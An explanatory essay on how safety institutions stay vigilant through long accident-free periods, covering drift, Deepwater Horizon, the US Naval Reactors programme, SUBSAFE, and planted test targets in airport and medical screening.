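# Institutional designs that sustain vigilance through long periods without incidents

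## Why do institutions relax when nothing goes wrong?

Some organizations exist largely to prevent or prepare for events that almost never happen. Nuclear regulators, offshore drilling inspectors, pandemic planners and the intelligence staff who watch for surprise attacks can spend whole careers without seeing the event they guard against. Vigilance here means an institution's continuing effort to look for and stay ready for a disaster that is not happening. It tends to fall during quiet periods, which are long stretches without a serious accident, attack or outbreak of the relevant kind. Governments and companies have tried many designs to sustain it, including permanent inspectors, surprise drills, protected budgets and compulsory safety reviews. A newer question is whether any of these would work for advanced AI, where the hazard keeps changing.

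Quiet periods usually include near misses, events that could have become accidents but did not. They also include precursors, which are faults or events on a known path to a serious accident, such as a corroded valve on a gas line. Institutions often do little about either until a disaster happens. Funding and attention then rise sharply and decline again over the following years, a pattern known as panic and neglect.

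This neglect is hard to explain because the people involved are seldom stupid or indifferent. Four causes seem to account for most of it: people draw too much comfort from a clean record, daily practice gradually becomes less safe, prevention costs money but produces nothing visible, and those who remember the last disaster leave.

### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose serious accidents at a plant happen at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The probability of seeing none in *n* years is then e^(−rn), which falls below 5% when rn is greater than about 3, or when r is greater than about 3/n. So after *n* years without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

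The bound is weak. Twenty quiet years rule out only rates above 0.15 a year, or roughly one accident every seven years. Showing by silence alone that a plant has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year would take about 3,000 years. Pooling helps, because a hundred plants build up 2,000 plant-years in two decades, but only if the plants really are alike and the rate holds still. (If the hazard is rising, the quiet past is an even poorer guide.)

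A second calculation shows how little a good record should change anyone's mind. A yearly hazard of 1 in 50 would be appalling for a plant that could kill hundreds of people, yet such a plant has about a 67% chance (e^(−0.4)) of going twenty years without an accident. A sound plant with a yearly hazard of 1 in 500 has about a 96% chance. If a plant is initially as likely to be degraded, with the 1 in 50 hazard, as it is to be sound, then by Bayes' rule twenty quiet years lower the probability that it is degraded from 50% to 0.67/(0.67 + 0.96), or about 41%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 164 quiet years. A single accident would multiply the odds of degradation by about ten, and it would take about 128 quiet years to offset that increase.

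A manager who relaxes slightly after twenty years without an incident is reasoning correctly, because those years are evidence that the risk is lower. The mistake is relaxing more than the evidence justifies, and it gets worse when people think one year at a time. A 2% annual risk looks small enough to ignore in any one year, but over a thirty-year career it adds up to about a 45% chance of at least one incident.

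### Drift

The calculation treats the plant's condition as fixed, but in practice that condition tends to deteriorate. Pressure from cost, schedule and habit gradually loosens safety practice, without any single decision to accept more risk. This is called drift, and the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen developed an influential model of it.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as a point moving within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the firm, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe and may lead to an accident if nobody can undo it. People keep trying small variations in how they do things, which Rasmussen compared to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. Managers push for lower costs, which moves the work away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to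 do the job, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures bias the movement towards the safety boundary, and ordinary business does little to counter them.

Layered defences, the standard protection in hazardous industries, hide a gradual move toward danger. When several barriers stand between a fault and a disaster, someone who bypasses one sees no consequence. Whether the shortcut is safe depends on what other people, perhaps in other departments, have done to the remaining barriers. Rasmussen described this pattern in the case of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. The people responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, schedules, docking and the ship's design had each economised in their own area at different times, and none of them could see the combined effect. Rasmussen concluded that, under cost pressure, such defences "are likely to degenerate systematically through time".

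People can also fail to notice that their practice is moving, because they see departures from their own standards so often, without harm, that they stop regarding them as departures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called this the normalization of deviance. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a set of course notes on safety, outlines the case. The shuttle's design goal allowed no failures in the joints of the booster rockets, but engineers found damage to the O-rings, the seals in those joints, after 14 of the 24 earlier flights. They tracked the damage, and managers approved waivers. Because no flight had ended in disaster, people came to feel that the damage was not dangerous. The seals then failed completely on an unusually cold launch day.

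The rule of three also applies to the fourteen damaged flights that returned without a loss. It puts the upper bound on the chance of losing a damaged shuttle at about 3/14, or one in five. NASA interpreted these near misses as successes.

Some safety researchers distrust the whole idea of drift. The same notes quote Sidney Dekker's objection that departures from procedure precede safe outcomes as well as accidents, so an investigator working backwards from an accident will always find some. Erik Hollnagel goes further and argues that such variation is normally a drift to success, as people learn to handle situations that the rule-writers did not foresee. This is a fair criticism of the case evidence, most of which comes from events studied because they ended in accidents. *On the Edge*, an in-depth study of two nuclear plants with contrasting reputations for safety, is less open to this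 criticism because it examines movement within the safety border rather than accidents. The plant with the better reputation moved towards the border after a large cut in its resources, as Rasmussen's model predicts, though two plants are a small sample. The study also found that organizations near the border often changed course only after painful public incidents, which repeats the pattern of panic and neglect within a single firm.

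### A visible bill and an invisible product

Suppose a prevention programme costs $10 million a year and keeps a plant in the sound state from the earlier example rather than the degraded one. If an accident costs $5 billion, the programme saves about $90 million a year in accident losses on average, but a manager can still do well by cancelling it. Over a five-year posting, the degraded plant has about a 90% chance of no accident, compared with 99% for the sound one. A manager who cancels the programme saves $50 million over that period and usually leaves the same clean record as one who keeps it.

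Public bodies face a similar problem. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the presidential inquiry into the 2010 Gulf oil spill, examined the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in the United States. It found that the agency's budget for leasing, environmental protection and oversight had shrunk or stayed roughly flat over twenty years, while deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico expanded dramatically. ISHN's *Another oil spill disaster likely without reforms says commission* reproduces this finding. The commission also concluded that the lack of major crises and the remarkable returns from deepwater reserves had led the industry's business culture into "a false sense of security", and that government had been complacent as well.

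### Forgetting, and how fast it happens

Even an institution with perfect incentives loses the people who remember its accidents. If one employee in ten leaves each year, only about 12% of those who worked through an accident are still there twenty years later. Their replacements know of it only from training or stories, if they know of it at all. Whole communities can lose the memory of a flood in the same way.

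Measurements of the decay are scarce, but one of the better ones concerns American households. Gallagher's (2013) *Learning about an Infrequent Event* tracked flood insurance in communities across the United States from 1990 to 2007, a period with 643 floods serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration. The study compared the number of policies per person in each year before and after a flood with the number in the year just before it, controlling for fixed differences between communities and for statewide changes each year. Take-up showed no trend before a flood. It rose 8% in the year of the flood and peaked the next year at 9% above the pre-flood level. It then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

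Price cannot explain the spike, because the federal government sets the premiums and a flood leaves them almost unchanged. New information can explain little of it, if any. Most communities already had decades of flood records and detailed maps, so one more flood should barely have changed anybody's estimate of the risk. Gallagher's simulation of homeowners who used the full fifty-year history could not reproduce the pattern. A model in which people forget past floods, or count only the years they have lived in the place, fits better.

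The study is less conclusive about turnover. Take-up fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed relatively flat in shrinking ones, which would fit newcomers not having seen the flood. But when Gallagher compared counties by their actual rates of in-migration, the difference was not statistically significant. The data also don't show whether a resident dropped a policy or sold the house and left. Finally, the study covers households, and a regulator with files and a training department ought to forget more slowly, though we can't tell how much more slowly from insurance data.

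### Deepwater Horizon: a good record of the wrong thing

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from the drilling company Transocean. Eleven people died, and oil ran into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. About seven hours before the blowout, according to Hopkins's *Management Walk-Arounds*, four senior managers from the two companies had arrived by helicopter, largely to stress the importance of safety. They had also come to congratulate the crew on its injury record. Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)* gives that record as seven years without a lost-time injury, meaning one that keeps a worker off normal duties, while Dekker and Pitzer's *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (2015) gives six. The federal accident investigation report, the Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well*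 (2016), confirms the celebration of an excellent injury rate but gives no number of years.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) records that the rig's captain was showing the visitors around that evening when the drilling crew noticed abnormal pressures. The investigation also found an example of drift. The crew routinely set certain gas detectors to register on a control panel without sounding an alarm, because false alarms woke people who were asleep.

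A plainer warning had come six weeks earlier. On 8 March the well took a kick, an unwanted flow of fluid or gas from the rock into the well, and the crew were slow to respond. Blowouts begin with an uncontrolled kick, so this was both a precursor and a near miss. Transocean attributed the kick to abnormal pressure and identified no corrective actions. The Chemical Safety Board found that neither BP nor Transocean investigated the event for its safety implications. After the disaster, however, a BP team leader called the crew's response "very poor".

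Hopkins thinks the visitors, all former drilling engineers or rig managers, would almost certainly have stopped the job if they had looked at the well instead of at hazards like slips and falls. Dekker and Pitzer regard this sort of judgment as hindsight, and they may be right about that afternoon. But their objection applies less to the misreading of the record, which had gone on for years and which BP had encountered before. In March 2005 an explosion at the company's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that contract workers there had just returned from a lunch honouring their injury record.

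Injury counts are a poor guide to the risk of major accidents because the two have different causes. Slips, falls and dropped objects are frequent, and gloves, boots and handrails prevent many of them. Blowouts and explosions are rare, and preventing them depends on well design, maintenance, pressure monitoring and communication between firms. A company can reduce injuries for a decade without making a blowout any less likely. Small injuries also vastly outnumber disasters, so they dominate any statistic that combines the two. After the blowout, BP's chief executive wrote to staff that the key safety measures had been improving and that the accident was a terrible exception to the trend. But that trend was in injuries and didn't measure the risk of the blowout that sank the rig.

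The Chemical Safety Board lists other sites with the same history. A Phillips chemical plant had worked several million hours without a lost-time injury before explosions killed 23 people in 1989, and a Tesoro refinery won a national safety award a few weeks before a fire killed seven in 2010. These cases prove only that a low injury rate is compatible with grave danger, because a list of disasters leaves out the sites with equally good figures that never had one. Dekker and Pitzer cite stronger evidence, a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 in which reported incidents and deaths correlated at −0.82. Sites that reported fewer incidents had more deaths. Some sites were probably reporting less, since minor accidents seem unlikely to protect people. Dekker and Pitzer warn that holding people to account for low numbers encourages them to suppress bad news.

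### What a remedy has to supply

Counting precursors instead of accidents can reveal a plant's condition much sooner. Suppose the plant in the earlier example has about a hundred precursors for every serious accident. It would then produce two precursors a year if degraded, or one every five years if sound. Two years without a precursor would cut the chance that the plant is degraded from 50% to under 3%, whereas twenty years without an accident cut it only to 41%. This works only if staff report precursors honestly, and bonuses for low counts give them a reason not to.

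Urging people to be careful is a weaker tool. Rasmussen conceded that safety campaigns can counter the pressures of cost and convenience, but only while the campaigns are continuous, and leaders lose interest in sustaining them during quiet periods. For flood insurance, Gallagher instead suggested multi-year contracts or automatic renewal, which would hold households to the choice they made while a flood was fresh in their minds.

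A design counts as a remedy if it creates a signal, a cost or a duty that does not depend on a recent disaster. Drill results and counts of precursor events are signals. An insurance premium that rises when an inspector finds faults imposes a cost even in years without accidents. A safety review that the law requires on a fixed date is a duty that remains even if nobody remembers the reason for it.

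## How has the US Naval Reactors program stayed alert for decades?

The US Navy operates about a hundred nuclear reactors, most of them in submarines and aircraft carriers whose crews live close to the machinery. Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Department of Energy organization in charge of them, has never had a reactor accident. This record makes it a natural example for anyone who thinks an institution can stay vigilant indefinitely.

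*Naval Reactors (NR)*, by Krahn, a former engineer in the organization, recounts the program's history. Hyman Rickover, a naval captain who seemed to be near retirement, started the work in 1946 with a small group of officers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Within seven years the group was running the country's first power reactor, a land-based prototype for the submarine Nautilus. Rickover stayed in charge for 34 years.

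NASA (2003) published a detailed account of how Naval Reactors works, after sending a team to compare the Navy's safety methods with its own. By then Naval Reactors had accumulated 5,400 reactor-years of operation across 27 plant designs. An accident-free record of that length puts the 95% upper bound on the average accident rate at about one per 1,800 reactor-years, by the rule of three. No single plant could produce evidence this strong. Even so, a fleet of 103 reactors with an accident rate at that bound would have an accident about every 17 years, so the record doesn't show that the danger is negligible.

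### Choosing people who worry

Safety researchers call the attitude Rickover wanted "chronic unease", a standing suspicion among managers and staff that something is wrong even when the record is good. Flin, in *Enhancing Safety Performance*, credits the term to a 1997 book by the psychologist James Reason. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) described the aim as "not forgetting to be afraid". In a passage from the 1997 book reproduced by Traficom, Finland's transport agency, Reason warned that unease is hard to sustain when the feared event has never happened, or happened long ago to somebody else.

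The research on chronic unease is thin. *Chronic unease for safety in managers* (Fruhen, Flin and McLeod, 2014) found only nine articles describing it and drew five ingredients from them: pessimism, a tendency to worry, sustained attention, the ability to imagine what might go wrong, and flexible thinking. For *'Chronic unease' for safety in senior managers* (2016), Fruhen and Flin interviewed 27 senior managers, mostly to see whether the same five came up. The managers thought unease helped safety but had some bad effects on their business and on themselves. Interviews can't show whether uneasy managers have fewer accidents.

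Flin suspects that a moderate amount of unease works best, because managers consumed by worry make poor decisions. It is not yet known whether companies can instil it, and Flin thinks the idea may be more useful for choosing managers than for training them.

Naval Reactors chooses its people carefully. Three senior staff members interview each candidate for its headquarters, and then the director does. Krahn says that by the 1960s the organization had largely stopped hiring experienced outsiders and took graduates straight from university, so that it could train them in its own way. But temperament seems a weak safeguard by itself, since even an anxious engineer may eventually relax after never finding anything wrong. NASA mostly described routines that give worried engineers specific things to examine.

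### One director for every reactor

When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an executive order fixing the director's term at eight years, and Congress wrote the arrangement into law in 1984 and again in 1999. According to NASA, this is the longest fixed term in the American military. The director, a four-star admiral, is responsible for every naval reactor from design to disposal.

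A long term and responsibility for many reactors together give a director more reason to prevent accidents than either does alone. Suppose the true accident rate were 1 per 1,000 reactor-years. A manager who ran one reactor for five years would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing an accident, and could neglect prevention with little fear of being found out. A director responsible for 103 reactors over eight years would have about a 56% chance. Most of the difference comes from the number of reactors, but the longer term also gives a neglected problem more time to surface while the person who neglected it is still in charge.

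Because Naval Reactors is responsible for a reactor's whole life, it also avoids the kind of drift that led to the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. Its designers, crew trainers and maintenance planners all work for the same director. If a designer saves money by making a part harder to inspect, the same organization has to deal with the harder inspections for decades.

One person can't follow a hundred reactors without a great deal of information, and the structure is unusually flat so that it can reach the top. About 40 people report directly to the director, including 25 section heads at headquarters and the heads of field offices and main contractors. The field office heads and contractors also talk to the director privately at least every two weeks. In addition they write:

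| Who writes to the director | How often |
|---|---|
| Heads of field offices and their technical assistants | Every two weeks |
| General managers of the main contractors | Every two weeks |
| Many of the managers one level below them | Every four weeks |
| Captains of nuclear ships in operation | Every three months |
| Captains of nuclear ships under maintenance | Every month |

The fleet had 82 nuclear warships at the time, so captains alone sent more than 300 letters a year. The letters overlap on purpose, so a contractor could hide a problem only if the local field office, the ship's captain and the engineers at headquarters all missed it or kept quiet too. The letters also arrive whether or not anything has gone wrong, so technical problems still reach the director in quiet years.

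### Putting disagreement on paper

Changes to a reactor go through a slow written procedure. When engineers at one of the two contractor-run laboratories want to alter a part, such as a valve, they write a recommendation without first seeking headquarters' agreement, so that the laboratory forms its own judgement. If any of the engineers disagree, the recommendation has to include their objection and the reasons for overruling it.

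At headquarters, the engineer responsible for the valve drafts a reply and sends it to every section with a stake in it. Each reviewer must be satisfied that the change is sound in their own discipline and makes sense overall. The director receives a copy at the same time and can put the draft on hold. If the engineers and their section heads still can't agree, the objectors write a dissent, which the director considers alongside the proposal before ruling. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director when NASA visited, said he was uncomfortable making an important decision if he heard no differing opinions.

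This procedure counters drift by forcing someone to make each decision openly, sign it and defend it to colleagues, who may object in writing. It works best for designs and official procedures. Naval Reactors has to rely on training and inspection to prevent shortcuts by tired crews at sea, because crews don't submit those decisions in writing first.

The contracts remove some of the pressure to cut corners. The firms that run the two laboratories, and a third firm that buys equipment, recover their costs and earn a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they gain nothing extra by finishing early or reporting few incidents. Their main financial interest is in having the contract renewed. The shipbuilding contracts do reward low cost and timely delivery, so some of the pressure remains.

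Naval Reactors has no separate safety office that can veto a decision, although field staff can stop unsafe work on the spot. The head of its reactor safety section runs no equipment and is therefore fairly free of cost pressure, but the section is one voice among 25. If it loses an argument, the dispute goes to the director like any other. The reasoning is that engineers who expect a safety department to catch their mistakes may take less care. This arrangement depends heavily on the director. A careless one could do great damage, and the eight-year term would prolong it.

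### Worrying about blown fuses

Naval Reactors pictures its problems as a pyramid, an idea it adapted from the accident researcher H. W. Heinrich. Minor deficiencies form the wide base, with near misses above them, then incidents, and a reactor accident at the top. Staff report and correct the small events so that fewer large ones develop. After any incident, the ship's captain or the head of the facility must write directly to the director.

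Crews must report any deviation from the expected performance of equipment or people, which can include administrative slips. Soon after an event, the people involved meet to establish the facts without assigning blame. They then look for causes in the procedures, materials, personnel or design, and someone must later check that the correction worked. Other ships and sites receive the report so they can look for the same fault.

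Future captains learn the same lesson in training. One instructor lectures on megacuries of radioactivity and another on picocuries, a unit a million million million times smaller. The lectures are meant to teach them that a crew that worries about picocuries won't have to deal with megacuries.

The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examined this system in 1991. Its auditors read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 reports that nine land-based prototype reactors had produced since they began operating. Most described trivial events such as blown fuses, loose wires and trainee mistakes, and the auditors found that staff had reviewed them thoroughly. The auditors also looked at 919 formal audits that field offices had carried out at the laboratories over three years, almost one a day, and nearly all the problems in them were minor. They told Congress they had found no significant deficiencies.

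An admiral's attention to problems as small as blown fuses fits Reason's argument that, where bad events are rare, collecting data on incidents and near misses is the best way to keep people wary. The reports give staff real faults to find and fix, and keep them in the habit of reporting for when something serious turns up.

These reports concern the major hazard itself, unlike the injury counts on the Deepwater Horizon, because a loose connection or a misread procedure in a reactor plant can contribute to a reactor accident. Still, the pyramid rests on the assumption that correcting minor faults prevents major ones, and an organization that has never had a major accident cannot test this against its own record. The audit was also limited, since it covered only land-based reactors and could sample only events that somebody had chosen to report.

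### A disaster borrowed from NASA

Naval Reactors has had no accident of its own, so it teaches about accidents at other organizations. Its training covers the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and SL-1, a small US Army reactor. It also includes a three-hour seminar on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which draws on Diane Vaughan's study.

One of the laboratories has run the seminar since 1996. Instructors explain how the seals failed and review the events that led to the launch. Participants then discuss what the engineers and managers should have done, especially managers' duty to seek out minority opinions. By May 2003, more than 5,000 people had attended, in sessions averaging about 35 people. Fifteen senior NASA managers joined the 143rd session that month, about three and a half months after their agency lost a second shuttle, Columbia.

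Challenger seems a shrewd choice of case. Staff could easily dismiss a foreign reactor accident as the result of bad equipment or politics, but Challenger involved capable American engineers in a proud government programme with a good record. However, no one appears to have measured whether the seminar changes how people behave, and attendance figures can't show that.

### SUBSAFE, the other Navy model

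The Navy created SUBSAFE in response to the sinking of the submarine USS Thresher in 1963. The programme is meant to prevent flooding and make sure a submarine can recover from it. SUBSAFE covers the hull and the systems exposed to the sea, while Naval Reactors is responsible for the reactor. NASA (2002) studied SUBSAFE in the first stage of the same exchange.

A submarine needs SUBSAFE certification when it is built, and the Navy must maintain that certification through later maintenance and modernization. Builders must provide documentary evidence that their work meets the requirements. Auditors also examine the organizations doing the work, and a NASA team watched them audit the Electric Boat shipyard in Connecticut. Training continues to teach people about the loss of the submarine Thresher, which may have happened long before they were born.

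Unlike Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE has an office separate from the submarine project managers to check compliance, and the Navy's chief engineer controls the technical requirements. A project manager under pressure to save money can choose only among options that the engineers have already accepted. Since the Navy protects the same submarines with one program that has a separate safety office and one that doesn't, it is hard to argue that either having or lacking such an office is the key to staying vigilant.

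The two share a strict attitude to exceptions. They set requirements that builders can meet and almost never waive them. The shuttle programme set more ambitious requirements, expected to miss some, and had managers sign waivers for each departure. NASA's own team drew this contrast. It matters for drift because waivers attract attention only when they are rare.

SUBSAFE's record of losses is harder to use as evidence. NASA lists the sinking of the submarine USS Scorpion beside that of Thresher. A sinking counts against SUBSAFE only if the Navy had certified the boat, so a count of lost submarines doesn't measure how well certification works.

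### What else could explain the record?

NASA selected on success when it chose to study Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, because both already had a reputation for high reliability. If other organizations had flat structures, frequent letters and recorded dissent but suffered accidents anyway, NASA would not have found them this way. Research on high-reliability organizations generally has the same weakness. *Organizing for Reliability*, a book on the subject, acknowledges that the original researchers focused on how the organizations worked at the time and knew little about their past, although all of the organizations had taken many years to become so reliable.

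The hardware may account for much of the program's safety record. Naval reactors have large safety margins and tend to regulate themselves, so crews usually have time to respond when something fails. Designers avoid changing a proven plant unless the benefit is clear. An average organization might also run such forgiving reactors safely, though someone had to insist on building them that way.

Naval Reactors also depends on 30 to 35 critical suppliers, which are loyal and specialized. Many of the main firms do a large share of their business with the nuclear navy. Funding has also been fairly steady. The two laboratories employed about 5,500 people in 2003 and now employ nearly 8,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy*. The Navy wants ships every year, whether or not there has been a recent accident, so Naval Reactors has a powerful customer that most prevention agencies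 lack.

Military discipline probably helps, but it can serve goals other than safety. Reason describes how British warship crews between the 1860s and the 1880s, with no major war to fight, competed to have the shiniest ships. Their captains rewarded appearance, and sailors who were as obedient as any took massive watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they were no longer watertight.

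All of this is harder to judge because most of the technical requirements and safety analyses are classified. The civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new reactor designs, but no permanent outside inspectorate oversees the running reactors. Naval Reactors does circulate its incident reports internally. Soviet officials, by contrast, kept reports of nuclear mishaps even from people in the industry who needed them, and Reason counts this secrecy among the causes of Chernobyl.

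As of early 2026, the Department of Energy still reports no reactor accident in more than 75 years and no release of radioactivity that harmed health or the environment. It also cites outside surveys by the Environmental Protection Agency and by state and local governments that have found no discernible effect on radioactivity in the environment. A serious release would be hard to hide from these surveys, but they could not detect a near miss inside a submarine.

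### High reliability or normal accidents?

Two schools of thought disagree about how to interpret a record like this. High-reliability theory holds that organizations can run dangerous technology safely for very long periods if they maintain five habits: they are preoccupied with failure, distrust simple explanations, watch front-line work closely, build up their ability to recover, and defer to whoever knows most about a problem. Naval Reactors fits most of this description well, although its top leaders make the final decisions.

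The sociologist Charles Perrow took a more pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow classified technologies by how easily their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and by how tightly the parts are coupled, meaning how fast and how far a failure in one spreads to the others. Perrow argued that when a technology has both complex interactions and tight coupling, some accidents are inevitable however good the management. It is also hard to organize control of such a technology, because unexpected interactions call for people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and strict obedience, and an organization can't easily have both.

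The political scientist Scott Sagan extended the argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. Their public safety record was excellent, but Sagan found a series of alarming near misses. Extra safeguards sometimes made the system harder to understand or led people to rely on someone else's check. Sagan also suspected that the strong loyalty of military units, which high-reliability theorists admire, encourages people to conceal mistakes.

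Naval Reactors is a weaker test of this dispute than it appears. NASA judged its reactors to be less tightly coupled than the space shuttle or the submarines that carry them, because reactor failures are unlikely to lead quickly to major damage. The designers also limit the complexity that operators face. Naval reactors have only alarms that require a response, and crews don't routinely run the plant with any of them uncorrected. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, more than 50 alarms were already active before the accident, and about 100 more went off when it began. Perrow's theory doesn't predict frequent accidents in systems with as much slack as naval reactors have. The record is therefore compatible with both schools, and it suggests that making a dangerous system less tightly coupled may work better than relying on an organization to manage a tightly coupled one.

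### The missing exam file

Sagan's point about loyalty found some support in 2014. On 3 February a sailor reported that people at the Navy's nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, were cheating on a qualification exam, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating Alleged at Navy Nuclear Reactor School*. The Navy announced the allegation the next day. Garamone (2014) reported in *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School* that about 30 of the site's 150 watch-standers were under investigation.

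Sailors on a moored training ship passed around a file of past exams and answer keys for at least seven years, according to the Navy findings summarized in *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014). The file had probably gone missing between 2004 and 2006. The exam was for people who wanted to supervise and instruct others. PBS's *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (2014) reported that by August the Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors and ten more were under criminal investigation.

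Admiral John Richardson, then the director, said there was never any question that the reactors were operating safely. He attributed the long delay to the fact that the cheating stayed within one unit and commanding officers apparently didn't know of it, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Richardson promised to hold officials accountable and ordered a self-evaluation of the whole programme, according to Courthouse News.

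Nobody has linked the cheating to a reactor fault, and the Navy acted quickly once it knew. But the programme uses exam results to check whether people still know their jobs, and at Charleston some of those results were false for years. When NASA visited, teams of about 20 senior headquarters staff were evaluating each training site every two years. If that schedule held, at least three such teams visited Charleston while the file was in circulation. The layers of audit did not expose the cheating, which came to light when one sailor reported it out of conscience.

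### Could another organization copy it?

Naval Reactors officials have differed on whether the program's lessons apply elsewhere. Soon after the NASA exchange, the deputy director warned in testimony to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites, that the lessons might not transfer to organizations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience. Mosquera (2004) was more confident. The main lesson of *Technical Culture & Safety*, a set of Naval Reactors briefing slides, was that safety should be part of each worker's daily job, and Mosquera thought this applied to other "complex and unforgiving technologies".

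Krahn, who joined the safety board's staff after leaving Naval Reactors, complained that many people in the Department of Energy used the differences as a reason to learn nothing. Naval Reactors didn't start with its present system either. Its early hiring had mixed results, and it developed its methods over years, often by borrowing from existing Navy schools.

Some of the methods look easy to copy. Any organization can require written dissent, lower its threshold for incident reports and have its head read regular letters from the field, provided the head has the technical knowledge to understand them. Others depend on circumstances that few organizations share. The eight-year term required an executive order and a statute. Fixed fees and slow, cautious design changes suit a customer that has no competitor to beat to market.

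After studying Naval Reactors, which had no powerful safety office, NASA's team suggested that the agency strengthen its independent safety groups and consider giving them a larger role in critical decisions. That is closer to SUBSAFE's design than to Naval Reactors'. Making safety everyone's job is reasonable when nearly every manager is a nuclear engineer who expects to be responsible for the problem for an entire career. An agency with less expertise, or with managers who move on every few years, has more need for someone with the authority to block unsafe decisions.

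## Can drills and planted test cases keep people alert?

Naval Reactors gives its engineers a steady supply of small, real faults to find. Airport screeners and pandemic planners have nothing like that, so their employers often create artificial events. Airports plant pictures of weapons among the X-ray images of real bags to keep individual screeners alert. Governments stage imaginary accidents and outbreaks to test whether whole organizations can respond. Researchers have studied planted cases in controlled experiments, but nobody can randomly assign countries to hold pandemic exercises, so the evidence on large drills comes mostly from their history.

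### Why people miss rare things

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search for targets in images somewhat like those on an airport X-ray screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe attributed it to people giving up each search sooner after a long run of images without a target.

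Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. They had twenty adults look for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and gave half of them an extra key for reversing their previous answer. Without that key, misses rose from 10% to 31% as the share of images containing a tool fell from 50% to 2%. With it, misses rose from 4% to 10%, which was not a statistically significant increase. A chance to correct the previous answer may therefore prevent many errors in fast, repetitive work. It seems less likely to help radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, whereas these volunteers took under three seconds per image. More recently, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed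 most of these misses to drifting attention.

The effect also shows up in hospitals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later examined the same hundred cases in a session where half had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers in that session, but 30% had been missed in ordinary work. (Some of the gap may have another cause, since people probably try harder in a session they know to be a study.)

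Common threats don't keep people alert to rare ones. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time.

### Planting the thing people are looking for

Most attempts to fix the low-prevalence effect have failed. Wolfe's group tried seven, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was a burst of images with frequent targets and feedback on each answer, though it also produced more false alarms. Airport screeners seem to respond similarly. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to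 Detect* describes a test in which screeners inspected five sets of bags, with many weapons only in the fourth. They did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the extra targets throughout the task instead of grouping them together. Volunteers looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary images, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 images with planted Ts raised detection in the ordinary images without increasing false alarms.

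In a second, less encouraging experiment, volunteers had to look for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. People inspected about as many items as before, but looked first at those resembling the most frequently planted target. Planted tests therefore seem to direct attention towards threats the designers have already imagined more than they increase attention overall.

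Airports have used planted targets for years, in a system called Threat Image Projection. The software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. It records the result and, if the screener reports a threat, reveals that it was fictitious. European Union rules require many airports to retrain screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum, and those screeners must pass a test before returning to work.

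The scores are valuable because real bombs are so rare that no number of years without an incident could establish how well a screener finds them. If a screener catches 88 of 100 planted weapons, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 80% to 93%.

But the score measures detection of real weapons only if the fake images look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of these images from a European airport where the average detection rate was 88%. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. The researchers argue that the system still serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images passed, but they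 warn that screeners may learn to spot the software's mistakes instead of weapons.

A checkpoint can also perform badly despite a high score. In a 2015 internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security, airport security failed to stop 95% of dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. That figure isn't directly comparable with the European 88%, because a covert test can involve body searches and other steps as well as X-ray images, which is a reason to run both kinds of test.

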